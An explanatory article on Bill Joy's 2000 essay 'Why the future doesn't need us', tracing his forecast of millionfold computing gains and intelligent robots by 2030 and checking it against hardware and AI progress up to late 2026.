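# Bill Joy's 2000 forecast of human-level machine intelligence by 2030

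## What Joy predicted, and why he came to believe it

Bill Joy is an American computer engineer. As a graduate student in the 1970s he began Berkeley Unix, a version of the Unix operating system that spread far beyond the university, and in 1982 he co-founded the computer maker Sun Microsystems. In April 2000, when Joy was Sun's chief scientist, the magazine *Wired* published his essay *Why the future doesn't need us*. Joy forecast that by 2030 manufacturers would likely be able to build computers a million times as powerful as the personal computers of the day, and that such advances seemed to make an intelligent robot possible by the same year. Most of the essay warns of the dangers of robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building things from single atoms and molecules), and considers how people might avoid them.

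Joy knew much more about the hardware half of this forecast than about the artificial intelligence half, which was outside his field. He had co-designed three microprocessor architectures, SPARC, picoJava and MAJC, so he had seen how fast chips improve and what might stop them. He wrote that in all his years of designing software and processors he had never felt that he was designing an intelligent machine, and that such a machine had always seemed very far in the future.

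### The conversation with Kurzweil

In the autumn of 1998, Joy spoke at Telecosm, a technology conference. Afterwards he was in the hotel bar with John Searle, a Berkeley philosopher who studies consciousness, when Ray Kurzweil joined them. Kurzweil is an inventor whose machines include the first one that could read aloud to the blind. He and Searle resumed an argument from their panel that day. Kurzweil held that technology would improve at an accelerating rate and that people would turn into robots or fuse with them. Searle replied that this could not happen, because robots could not be conscious. Joy had previously dismissed such talk as science fiction. This time he took it seriously, largely because of Kurzweil's record of building new things, which was a reason to listen to him but gave little support for any particular date.

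Kurzweil gave Joy part of a preprint of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, in which Kurzweil predicts that people will gain near immortality by merging with their technology. Joy was most troubled by a quoted passage about what would happen if computer scientists made machines that do everything better than people. Its writer argued that the machines would not need to seize power. People would let them make more and more decisions because the results were better, until society became too complex for anyone to run without them. Readers learn only on the next page that the writer was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. Joy thought Kaczynski was criminally insane but saw some merit in his reasoning.

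Around the same time, Joy read *Robot*, by Hans Moravec, a founder of the large robotics research programme at Carnegie Mellon University. Moravec expected robots to succeed humans, and compared the process to the arrival in South America of North American mammals, which wiped out nearly all the marsupials there. He argued that in a completely free market, robot industries would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until people could not afford to live. Joy then flew to Los Angeles to consult his friend Danny Hillis, who had co-founded the supercomputer company Thinking Machines. Hillis told him that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. This surprised Joy, and probably did not reassure him, since Hillis had not disputed that the changes would come.

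### Moore's law and the change of mind

Joy got his date for the arrival of an intelligent robot from the growth of computing power, not from these conversations. Engineers usually describe that growth with Moore's law. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chipmaker Intel, predicted in 1965 that the number of components on a chip would double every year, and in 1975 he revised this to every two years, according to Intel's *Press Kit* on the subject. In a looser version that became more famous, chip *performance* doubles every 18 months. Mollick (2006) traces how technical and popular writers came to state the law this way.

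Joy published no calculation, but his millionfold increase closely matches the popular version of Moore's law, in which computing power doubles every 18 months. At that rate, thirty years bring twenty doublings, which multiply computing power by 2<sup>20</sup>, or about 1.05 million. Doubling every two years would multiply it by about 33,000 over the same period, after fifteen doublings.

Before 1999, Joy thought Moore's Law might hold only until about 2010, when chips would start to run into physical limits, and he saw no obvious successor to silicon arriving in time. Others in the industry expected the limit a little later. Moore himself told an audience of developers in 1997 that the size of atoms would eventually limit how far circuits could shrink, and Kanellos (1997), in *Moore says Moore's Law to hit wall*, reported that one study put the limit at 2017. With a doubling every 18 months,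 Joy's old view allowed fewer than seven doublings after 2000, which would make machines about a hundred times as powerful. He later forecast a millionfold increase, and nearly all of the difference depends on what he learned in 1999.

Joy learned that molecular electronics, in which single molecules do the job of transistors etched into silicon, might work. He had been enthusiastic about nanotechnology in the 1980s, but physicists later persuaded him that it would not work soon, if at all. Then in the summer of 1999 the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that molecular electronics was now practical. Joy also credited Mark Reed, an electrical engineer at Yale, with showing him what the field could do. Joy now expected progress to match or beat Moore's law for another thirty years.

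This belief had a basis in recent research. In July 1999 chemists at UCLA and Hewlett-Packard announced simple logic gates made from molecules called rotaxanes. Their leader, James Heath, told the Los Angeles Times, in *Molecular Computer Takes a Major Stride*, that he hoped to fit the power of 100 workstations into a grain of sand in about a decade. Reed and Tour (2000), in *Computing With Molecules*, were more cautious, pointing out that each rotaxane switch contained well over a million molecules and could switch only once. Their groups at Yale and Rice had since made a switch that worked repeatedly, from a layer of about 1,000 molecules, and a memory element that held its charge for nearly ten minutes. But a useful circuit needs millions or billions of such devices wired together. Nobody knew how to do that, and Reed and Tour thought it too early to say whether anyone ever would.

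Joy's two informants also had a business interest in the technology by the time his essay appeared. John Markoff (2000) reported in the *New York Times* article *Molecular Structure Used in Circuit System* that Reed and Hasslacher were among the founders of Molecular Electronics Corp., which was incorporated in December 1999. The company had no working prototype and expected to have one in 18 to 24 months. Joy therefore extended his forecast by twenty years partly on the word of people who were about to go into business selling the technology it depended on, though this does not show that Hasslacher misled him the summer before.

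### What the essay says about 2030

Joy made three statements about the period around 2030, and they differ a good deal in strength.

Joy was most confident about hardware. By 2030, he wrote, "we are likely to be able to build machines, in quantity," that are a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. This *hardware claim* includes a number, a date and a rough probability, and the words "in quantity" mean that a single laboratory machine would not count. Joy did not specify how to measure power or what the machines should cost, though the comparison with personal computers suggests machines that many people could buy.

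A little further on, Joy wrote of "the prospect of human-level computing power in about 30 years". This means enough operations per second to do the work of a human brain, whether or not anyone has the software to use them. He gave no figure for the brain's computing power, saying only that a millionfold gain would be enough for "the dreams of Kurzweil and Moravec", who had each estimated it.

The *robot claim* is Joy's answer to how soon someone could build an intelligent robot: "The coming advances in computing power seem to make it possible by 2030." The claim is weak because Joy hedged it with "seem" and "possible" and attached no probability to it. An engineer could agree that such a robot will be possible by 2030 and still think it quite unlikely that anyone will have built one. Joy himself hoped that people would choose not to build one.

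He also gave no test for when a robot counts as intelligent. The passage from Kaczynski concerns machines that outdo people at everything, while Moravec's robots run whole industries. Joy implies another standard in his next sentence, where he calls it "only a small step" from an intelligent robot to a *robot species*, meaning robots that can make evolved copies of themselves. Readers of the essay might disagree about whether a machine qualifies if it does intellectual work as well as people do but has no body and cannot build anything. So "human-level machine intelligence by 2030" is a fair short name for what Joy had in mind, but it is firmer and more precise than anything he wrote.

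Put in order, the reasoning runs like this:

1. Silicon chips go on improving at the pace of Moore's law until they approach their physical limits, around 2010.
2. Molecular electronics takes over and keeps up the pace, or beats it, until 2030.
3. Manufacturers can therefore build, in quantity, machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000 (the hardware claim).
4. Machines of that power have human-level computing power.
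5. Human-level computing power makes an intelligent robot possible (the robot claim).
6. Intelligent robots soon make evolved copies of themselves and become a robot species.
7. Humans may not survive the competition with that species.

Joy's support for the steps is uneven. He argued for the first three from his own work in computing. He took the fourth and much of the seventh from Kurzweil and Moravec, and he gave the fifth a single sentence. He also supplied a reason to doubt the fifth when he wrote that software is fragile and that engineers tend to overestimate their ability to design things. Joy concluded from this that a future with intelligent machines would probably go worse than its enthusiasts imagined, though he could as easily have concluded that it would come later.

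An earlier version of the forecast suggests that Joy added the robot date late. On 2 October 1999 he gave a short talk to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, which the Academy printed the following spring as *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads* (2000). The talk made the hardware claim in nearly the same words, with the year 2029, but said only that we "may well" create artificial intelligence that exceeds our own "within the next century". Six months later Joy gave the same year for intelligent robots as for the hardware. The two versions do not contradict each other, because a robot can be intelligent without exceeding us.

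Joy used the date to support a warning about genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, which he grouped together as GNR. He argued that all three could produce things that copy themselves, and that small groups could misuse them with knowledge alone, without rare materials or large facilities. He proposed *relinquishment*, which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge. If human-level machine intelligence arrived by 2030, people already alive would face the dangers of robotics. His fears about genetics did not depend on the date, because he thought genetic engineering was already very far along.

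### The first responses

On 12 March 2000, before the magazine carrying Joy's essay was on sale, the *Washington Post* ran Joel Garreau's *From Internet Scientist, a Preview of Extinction*. Joy told Garreau that he meant the essay to recall Albert Einstein's 1939 letter alerting President Roosevelt to the possibility of an atomic bomb. In Garreau's paraphrase, Joy found it credible that computers would be a million times as powerful by 2030, and he respected the possibility that robots might exceed humans in intelligence. When Garreau asked how he would stop all this, Joy began an answer about Sun as an ethical innovator, then admitted that he was trailing off.

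Markoff (2000) followed in the *New York Times* on 13 March and treated Joy's standing as the news. Warnings about technology usually came from social critics or from scientists outside the mainstream, but Joy was a leading figure in an industry that almost always took a sunny view of its own effects. Nathan Myhrvold, then on leave as Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Markoff that people had made apocalyptic predictions for as long as there had been technology, and that each time they thought the next generation was the really frightening one. A day later, the Globe and Mail's *Technology close to being out of control, respected Silicon Valley figure writes* (2000) told Canadian readers about supersmart machines that might force mankind into extinction. By then, the coverage had mostly dropped Joy's qualifiers, "seem" and "possible".

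The essay made less of an impression within the industry. In early April, Joy told Lakshmi Chaudhry, who wrote *Valley to Bill Joy* (2000) for Wired News, that "there has not been a broad outpouring of concern within the industry." He thought ordinary people saw the point more easily. Joy's own chief executive, Scott McNealy, was among the exceptions. He wrote in a letter to *Wired* that Joy's record of predictions was reason enough to think harder about the issues. But most of the technologists Chaudhry quoted were unmoved. Moravec said that people would inevitably turn into robots and that this was desirable. Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnology researcher, called relinquishment impossible, and foolish if other countries went ahead. John Koza, who worked on genetic programming, said that scientists had discussed all these issues in the early 1990s.

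These replies discuss Joy's warning and his remedy, but not the year 2030. The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000) was an exception. The British technology site called the essay a landmark and noted how much Joy relied on Moore's law and molecular electronics, but it doubted that a robotic world was possible "in our lifetimes, if at all". Its main reason was the "relative failure of artificial intelligence" up to then, a fair description of the field in 2000. It also wondered whether someone might one day prove that a machine can never be more intelligent than its inventor, but gave no argument for that.

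## Have computers become a million times as powerful?

Joy's hardware claim is the easiest part of the forecast to check, because manufacturers publish the speeds of their chips. The best desktop computers have roughly kept to the pace his forecast requires, if one counts their graphics processors. The newest data-centre chips are already more than a million times as fast as a personal computer from 2000 at the kind of arithmetic that AI programs use. Ordinary processors, memory and prices have improved much more slowly, and the molecular electronics that Joy counted on contributed nothing to these gains.

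### The schedule and the starting point

Joy's millionfold gain requires computing power to double every 18 months for thirty years. At that rate it would double 17.8 times between April 2000 and December 2026, so a computer should now be about 225,000 times as powerful as a personal computer of 2000. If power doubled every two years instead, it would now be only about 10,000 times as great. Even on the 18-month schedule, nearly four fifths of the millionfold gain comes after 2026.

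Joy did not say how powerful a personal computer was in 2000. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), Moravec wrote that 1,000 MIPS, or a billion instructions a second, was "just appearing in high-end personal computers". *Is AI Near a Takeoff Point?* (2006), by the nanotechnology writer J. Storrs Hall, gives a similar figure for what $1,000 bought in 2000. Most PCs were slower, so this baseline makes a millionfold increase harder to reach. Measured against a PC half as fast, every ratio below would double.

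Makers of graphics processors count floating-point operations (sums and products of numbers with a decimal point) instead of instructions. Grace (2015), writing for the research group AI Impacts, converted between the two with a formula from the Oxford researchers Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom: millions of floating-point operations per second = 2.3 × MIPS<sup>0.89</sup>. For 1,000 MIPS this gives 1.08 billion operations per second, so one billion per second can serve as the baseline in either unit.

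### What one machine can do

According to Tom's Hardware's *RTX 5090*, NVIDIA's card of that name is the most powerful consumer graphics card ever made. Its peak speed is 104.8 trillion calculations a second with 32-bit numbers, which are 32 binary digits long. The card is faster with shorter numbers, and HMC Tech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Full Specs* lists those speeds. NVIDIA is now bringing a data-centre chip called Rubin into full production. Its peak speed is 130 trillion calculations a second at 32 bits and 35 quadrillion at 4 bits. The table divides such speeds by one billion calculations a second, the speed of a fast PC in 2000.

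| Measure | Gain since 2000 | Against the 225,000 due |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary desktop processor, peak | a few thousand | far behind |
| RTX 5090, 32-bit | 105,000 | about half |
| RTX 5090, 16-bit | 210,000 to 420,000 | on schedule or ahead |
| RTX 5090, 4-bit | 1.7 million | ahead |
| Rubin, 32-bit | 130,000 | over half |
| Rubin, 16-bit | 4 million | far ahead |
| Rubin, 4-bit | 35 million | far ahead |

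The RTX 5090 went on sale in early 2025, when the gain due was about 95,000 times. Its 32-bit speed was on schedule then but has since fallen behind. Rubin's 32-bit figure is also debatable. Wccftech lists a separate speed of 400 trillion operations a second for multiplying matrices (large tables of numbers) at 32 bits, which would put the chip ahead of schedule.

Chips work faster on shorter numbers. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, which is too few for most calculations but often enough for AI models. A 4-bit multiplication is less work than a 32-bit one, so the largest figures in the table overstate the gain. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, adjusts for this by multiplying the number of operations by the number of bits in each. On this measure the RTX 5090 reaches about 6.7 quadrillion bit-operations a second, whether it works with 16, 8 or 4 bits, against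 32 billion for the PC of 2000. The ratio is about 210,000, almost exactly on schedule. For Rubin it is about 4.4 million.

This is probably the fairest single measure, but it covers only matrix multiplication, which takes up most of the work in AI programs and much less in other software. The speeds are also theoretical peaks, whereas Moravec took his MIPS figures from benchmark programs, and the difference can be large. In 1992 he tried to run a robot's mapping program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors. After half a dozen attempts he got at most about 40 MIPS, twice the speed of the computer on his desk, because the processors passed data to each other so slowly. He described this in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998). Few programs reached the peak speeds of processors in 2000 either, so comparing peak with peak might reduce the ratios by a factor of two to four, which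 would put the desktop machine a few years late.

Ordinary processors are behind schedule on any measure. In a passage that Grace quotes, Moravec put a home computer of 2009 at about 10,000 MIPS, a tenfold gain in nine years when the forecast required a 64-fold gain. A fast desktop processor of 2026 runs at five or six times the clock speed of a good one in 2000 and has sixteen or more cores, each of which can do dozens of 32-bit calculations per clock tick. Together, these make it a few thousand times as fast in theory, but most programs gain far less. Memory has grown even more slowly. Moravec's robots of 2000 had hundreds of megabytes, and the RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes, roughly a hundred times as much.

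Both chips also meet Joy's "in quantity" condition. Shops sell the RTX 5090, and a single planned installation in Japan will use 27,500 Rubin chips. Joy wrote of machines a million times as powerful as personal computers, but did not say that they would be personal computers themselves, so Rubin has arguably made the hardware claim true four years early. This argument has limits, though, because such chips cost tens of thousands of dollars and fall well short of a millionfold gain at 32 bits.

 

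### What a dollar buys

US consumer prices have nearly doubled since 2000, so the $1,000 that bought a billion operations a second then is worth about $1,900 now, close to the RTX 5090's list price of $1,999. At that price, the gain in 32-bit operations per inflation-adjusted dollar would be about 100,000-fold, excluding the cost of the rest of the computer.

Few buyers pay the list price. The cheapest American listings for the RTX 5090 passed $5,000 in September 2026, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's RTX 5090 cards are ending up in AI servers in bulk* (2026). At that price, the gain in computing power per dollar is about 40,000-fold, less than a fifth of what was due by then under Joy's forecast. Measured at 4-bit precision, the gain would still be above 600,000-fold.

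Growth over the longer record was also slower than Joy's forecast required. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) tracks the 32-bit speed of graphics processors per inflation-adjusted dollar of purchase price. Ponce's chart of these data rises from about 500 million calculations a second per dollar in 2008 to over 50 billion in 2022, a hundredfold gain. Doubling every 18 months would have produced a gain of more than 700-fold. The RTX 5090 offers about 50 billion per dollar at its list price and about 20 billion at $5,000, so buyers in late 2026 get less 32-bit speed for their money than they could in 2022.

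AI chips have done better. Their performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). The uncertainty range of 1.4 to 2.3 years includes Joy's 18 months. Performance per dollar barely rose until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. Epoch AI also finds that NVIDIA's GB300 delivers about 200 times the performance of the 2016 P100 at 5.5 times the price, which makes it 37 times as cost-effective. At Joy's pace, cost-effectiveness would have grown about 64-fold in those nine years.

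### What drove the growth

Molecular electronics did not become "enormously lucrative within this decade", contrary to Joy's expectation. In 2007 James Heath, whose group had made the rotaxane logic gates of 1999, and the chemist Fraser Stoddart reported a 160,000-bit rotaxane memory. Many of its bits did not work, and it never became a product. This bore out Reed and Tour's caution. Silicon, meanwhile, kept improving. The processor in the RTX 5090 has 92 billion transistors and is made on the 4-nanometre production line of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Founders Edition Review*.

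Moravec had judged this better than Joy. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) recalled that experienced engineers had also predicted the end of chip progress in the mid-1970s, when the finest details on a chip were about 3 micrometres across. Solutions had existed in research laboratories for years, and companies funded them once they needed them. He expected existing methods to last at least another decade and thought that humanlike robots would probably arrive without molecular computers. But he wrongly expected that components exploiting quantum interference would then start to replace ordinary transistors.

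Clock speeds on silicon chips stopped rising quickly, and designers used the extra transistors to do more calculations at once. NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090* lists 21,760 cores and a top clock speed of 2.41 billion ticks a second. Each core can do a multiplication and an addition per tick, so the card can do 21,760 × 2.41 billion × 2, or about 105 trillion, calculations a second. Compared with a PC that did one calculation per tick at a billion ticks a second, the card has a clock 2.4 times as fast and does more than 43,000 times as many calculations per tick.

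Much of this gain came early. The GTX 280, a graphics card from June 2008, could do 620 billion calculations a second, according to Epoch AI's list of chips. That made it 620 times as fast as the PC of 2000, when the schedule required only about 45 times. Since then the speed of such chips has doubled about every 2.3 years at a fixed precision, and the early lead over the schedule has disappeared. If that rate continues, a desktop card at 32 bits will be about 600,000 times as fast as the PC of 2000 by the end of 2030, less than one doubling short of Joy's million.

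Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect, came close to foreseeing the change in the 1998 commentary on Moravec's paper. He objected that Moravec assumed general-purpose computers. IBM's chess machine Deep Blue had used 256 specialised chips, and Clemmensen guessed that a reprogrammable $20 part could do the work of each. By his estimate, an engineer could add Deep Blue's power to a desktop computer for less than $6,000 and use it for other tasks too. Moravec granted the point and offered graphics hardware as another example, but thought that "even there the advantage may be fleeting". Motorola was leaving the modem business because ordinary processors could now do a modem's job in software. Clemmensen replied that hardware designers would find harder tasks for special chips. Reprogrammable parts did not become the main hardware for AI, but Clemmensen was right about specialised hardware in general,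 and graphics chips were the clearest case.

### Is a million enough for a brain?

Joy thought a millionfold gain would be enough for what Kurzweil and Moravec had in mind. Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power starts from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs do a similar job:

1. A program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or one movement in an image.
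2. The retina makes such detections at a million points, about ten times a second, which is 10 million detections a second.
3. Matching it therefore takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes 100 million MIPS, or 10<sup>14</sup> instructions a second.

Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue, which narrowly beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, had chips that did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, about a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is weak support for the estimate, because nobody has measured that fraction.

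Step 4 is the most doubtful. Sandberg objected in the commentary that tissue differs too much to compare by volume, and that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. He concluded that Moravec's figure might be ten to a hundred times too small, though his neuron count implies that it is ten to a hundred times too large. But Sandberg also made a separate estimate from the wiring of the cortex, with 10<sup>14</sup> links between groups of neurons, each carrying about 100 signals a second. At one instruction per signal, this gives 10<sup>16</sup> instructions a second, a hundred times Moravec's figure.

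Moravec replied that volume was the better guide, because evolution can make one large neuron as easily as two small ones and should get the most computation out of each unit of volume. He also rejected counting signals, because the result matters, not the number of steps the brain takes to reach it. He admitted that the retina might be more or less efficient than other tissue, so his figure could be too high or too low. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that his estimate was 10<sup>12</sup> operations a second in the 1970s, rose to 10<sup>13</sup> when he scaled up from the retina by neuron count, and reached 10<sup>14</sup> when he switched to volume.

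Kurzweil's figure is 10<sup>16</sup>. Hall attributes the gap between this and Moravec's figure to what each man wanted to copy. Moravec assumed efficient programs that do the same job as a piece of brain, while Kurzweil assumed a more detailed simulation of the brain itself. More detail requires far more computing power. Grace cites estimates by Sandberg and Bostrom that run from 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second for a network of simulated neurons to 10<sup>25</sup> for a simulation that includes the cells' chemistry.

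A million times the PC of 2000 is 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, ten times Moravec's figure and a tenth of Kurzweil's. Joy was therefore right about Moravec's requirement and somewhat optimistic about Kurzweil's. The RTX 5090 passed Moravec's figure in 2025 using 32-bit numbers, in line with his expectation that home computers would reach it before 2030. Rubin passes Kurzweil's figure, but only with numbers of 8 bits or fewer.

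Moravec also estimated the brain's memory at 100 million megabytes, assuming that each of its 100 trillion synapses (the connections between neurons) stores about one byte. The RTX 5090 has about one three-thousandth of that. A full rack of 72 Rubin chips has up to 75 million megabytes, including the memory of its ordinary processors.

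## From computing power to intelligent machines

A computer as powerful as a brain still needs a program that makes it behave intelligently. Joy's forecast therefore depends on the unstated premise that, given enough computing power, someone will soon find the software. His own experience as a designer suggested otherwise, since after twenty years of trying he still could not make ordinary computers as reliable as he wanted.

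In a short letter that *Wired* printed that July (*Letters to the Editor*, 2000), Jim Davies, a graduate student in intelligent systems at Georgia Tech, objected that much advanced AI research did not strain existing computers. He thought the bottleneck was understanding how intelligence works, in which case a million times more computing power might achieve very little.

Moravec had already defended the premise in a 1998 paper, arguing that AI had disappointed people for decades because its computers were too weak. General computing power grew 100,000-fold between 1960 and 1990, but AI programs still ran at about 1 MIPS because laboratories with little money bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones. After 1990 the power available to each program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998. Over the same years programs began to read print, recognise speech and drive vehicles across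 the country. In 1996 the program EQP ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer and proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had been unable to prove for sixty years.

In his commentary on the paper, the economist Robin Hanson wrote that these examples might be unrepresentative. He said many researchers had avoided chess, image analysis and speech recognition because those fields obviously needed more processing power. They chose fields where they thought the limit was a program's store of knowledge, and where faster chips would not necessarily help. Moravec answered that human intelligence is mostly unconscious and requires both fast processing and "terabytes of accumulated knowledge". When Hanson asked whether knowledge gathering would keep pace with hardware, Moravec said only that computing power was the main constraint for the time being.

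He then offered a simple model in which a thousand researchers each have a 100-MIPS workstation and the price of computing halves every year, so in year 20 each has the 100 million MIPS of a human brain. If their employer keeps only ten of them and spends the savings on supercomputers, the hardware is ready in year 14. But Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error by then. Hanson replied that the model needed an estimate of how many successful experiments a given mix of people and computers would produce. Joy's forecast has the same gap, since it is based on computing power and leaves out the work of finding the software.

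### Moravec's and Kurzweil's dates

Moravec expected robots to become intelligent in four stages, roughly as animals had. Moravec set these out in December 2000:

| Generation | Computing power | Comparable animal | Abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5,000 MIPS | Lizard | Almost any simple chore, exactly as programmed |
| Second | 100,000 MIPS | Mouse | Learns on the job from success and failure |
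| Third | 5 million MIPS | Monkey | Rehearses tasks in a simulation of its surroundings |
| Fourth | 100 million MIPS | Human | Reasons abstractly and generalises |

A second-generation robot would have several ways to do each step of a job. Separate software would reward or punish it for things such as working fast or breaking something, and it would come to favour the methods that had worked. The third generation would learn much faster by practising in a simulation that covered people's beliefs and feelings as well as physical objects. The fourth would add a reasoning program, which could use the simulation to connect its symbols to real things.

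Moravec gave a date only for the first generation, perhaps 2010. In the 1998 paper he expected computers suitable for humanlike robots in the 2020s, but said only that the robots themselves would be possible "before the middle of the next century". He told another commentator that *Robot*, the book Joy later read, described four decades of robot evolution, which suggests a date of about 2040. He was not entirely consistent, since he also wrote of working "towards AI around 2020". Still, his published timetable supports Joy's date for the hardware better than Joy's date for the robot.

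Kurzweil's date was closer to Joy's. In Wired's *Ray Kurzweil on Turing tests, brain extenders and AI ethics*, he recalled predicting human-level AI by 2029 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, the book Joy read in preprint. In Scientific American's *Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), he too allowed time for the software, expecting a $1,000 computer to match the brain by around 2020 and the software for intelligence to be largely ready by 2029.

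The hardware for Moravec's robots arrived roughly on time, but the robots developed more slowly than he predicted. He was right that small vacuum cleaners would learn their way around people's homes, but by 2010 nobody had built a robot that could do almost any simple chore. Abstract reasoning eventually appeared in software rather than in robots.

### Where the software came from

The programs that now reason and converse are neural networks. A neural network turns an input into an output using a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers set the parameters through training instead of writing rules for the network to follow. They first train a language model to predict the next *token*, a word or part of a word, in an enormous collection of text. Whenever the prediction is wrong, the training program adjusts every parameter slightly to make the right answer more likely.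 Later rounds of training reward answers that people prefer or that a computer confirms are correct.

Training takes far more computing than running the finished model. To process one token, a standard network needs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training needs about six, because the program must also work out how to adjust each parameter, and it repeats this for every token in the training text. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens:

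- **Running:** 2 × 175 billion = 3.5 × 10<sup>11</sup> operations per token.
- **Training:** 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = about 3.15 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations.

A fast PC of 2000, performing a billion operations a second, would have needed about six minutes per token to run GPT-3 and ten million years to train it. The machine Joy forecast, a million times as powerful, could run it at nearly 3,000 tokens a second, which is ample for using it, but would still need ten years to train it, even at its theoretical peak speed. Because training on a single machine would take far too long, developers connected thousands of chips, and the leading models of 2026 take much more training than GPT-3 did.

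Moravec foresaw this arrangement in 1998. He wrote that big computers "at the factory", perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own, would process large training sets under human supervision, and that manufacturers would copy the results into huge numbers of robots. But he did not expect anyone to spend much on it. He asked why anyone would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to make one artificial human when millions of real ones were available. David Villa, another commentator, answered that slightly more money might buy a machine cleverer than people, which could then help build better ones. Moravec replied that this would take at least hundreds of millions of dollars, and that too few people thought it would pay off.

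His own point about copying should have made him less sure, because a company that trains a model once can sell its use to millions of customers. It can therefore afford a computer that would be far too expensive for a single artificial worker. AI companies now spend far more than Moravec's figure of hundreds of millions of dollars. This spending is largely why capable software arrived before any $1,000 computer reached Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's power.

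Hanson was right that programs needed a great deal of knowledge, which faster processors did not supply. It came from the huge amount of writing that people put on the internet for their own reasons. Many researchers in 1998 had expected programmers to enter this knowledge by hand, but neural networks with enough computing power could extract it from text, so more computing power helped overcome the shortage of knowledge.

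Davies was right that faster chips alone would not be enough. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, a network design that relates all the words in a passage to one another at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel. Yet nobody had to understand human intelligence first, and researchers still understand only part of what happens inside the networks they train. Muehlhauser (2015), in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, warned that it was hard to divide the credit for such progress between hardware and software. Neural networks had improved through both new methods and graphics chips designed for other purposes.

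### Learning, language and brittle software

John Seely Brown, chief scientist of Xerox, and the researcher Paul Duguid doubted that more computing power would produce anything like a human mind. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, Brown and Duguid (2000) wrote that robots could not "learn in any significant way" and so would lack common sense for a long time. They thought computer science was about as far as ever from building a machine with the learning abilities, language, common sense or social skills of a five-year-old. They accused futurologists of counting "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", as though every step after the first were trivial.

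This was a reasonable description of the machines of 2000, but the part about language is now out of date. Language models hold long conversations, follow complicated instructions and explain university-level subjects. The comparison with a child is less one-sided on learning. GPT-3 trained on thousands of times as many words as a five-year-old has heard. Most models can pick up a new task from examples in a conversation, but they stop adjusting their parameters once training ends, while a child keeps learning from experience.

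Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist best known for his work on virtual reality, thought software was the obstacle. In *One Half a Manifesto*, published by Edge in September 2000, he described a "reverse Moore's Law" in which programs grew slower and more bloated as chips improved. Ten years earlier his laptop had indexed its files in an hour, but his much faster new one needed all night. One reason was that doubling the size of a problem often more than doubles the work. Another was what he called brittleness. Because software "breaks before it bends", a small incompatibility can stop a large program from working.

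Some of Lanier's colleagues hoped that a neural network would grow with Moore's law until it was clever enough to rewrite its own operating system. Lanier replied that in every system we know of, the parts that change quickly cannot change very much. Germs soon adapt to new drugs, but would take a very long time to evolve into owls. He saw no evidence that Moore's law could overcome these problems "without additional unforeseen intellectual achievements".

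In *One Half of an Argument*, Kurzweil (2001) agreed that hardware was necessary but not sufficient. He estimated that programmers' productivity doubled only every six years, while the price-performance of processors doubled every year. But he expected the software of intelligence to come mainly from models of the brain's several hundred regions, which he thought neuroscientists would complete within thirty years. He also pointed to methods such as neural networks, which can become complex without becoming as brittle as hand-written rules.

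Neural networks turned out to matter much more than detailed models of the brain, which today's AI systems hardly use. Kurzweil had named neural networks but relied mainly on brain models. Lanier's complaints still apply to much ordinary software, and he was right that progress would require new ideas as well as faster chips. But he underestimated how much a neural network could improve by getting larger.

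Mitchell Kapor, founder of the software company Lotus, bet Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. In this test, a machine tries to pass for a person in a typed conversation. Kapor argued in *Why I Think I Will Win* (2002) that most human knowledge comes from having a body and feelings and that nobody ever writes it down, so a machine could not learn it from books. But writing seems to contain more of this knowledge than he supposed. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, after five-minute conversations with it and a real person. An expert with two hours would be much harder to fool. Kapor's argument has held up better for physical skills, which people mostly learn by doing.

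Searle's objection that robots cannot be conscious does not affect the forecast, because a machine could do everyone's work, or build better machines, without feeling anything. The objection does matter to Kurzweil's hope that people will live on as robots, and he accepted that no instrument could settle whether a robot is conscious.

### What machines can do in late 2026

AI programs now exceed nearly all people at some kinds of intellectual work. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space (roughly, every well-behaved transformation of a space with infinitely many dimensions) maps some smaller, nonzero closed part of that space into itself. The paper proves that the answer is no by constructing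 a counterexample. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), from the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, an internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers. EQP had searched for a proof in one narrow branch of algebra, while the newer systems can also write software, summarise a legal case or discuss a novel.

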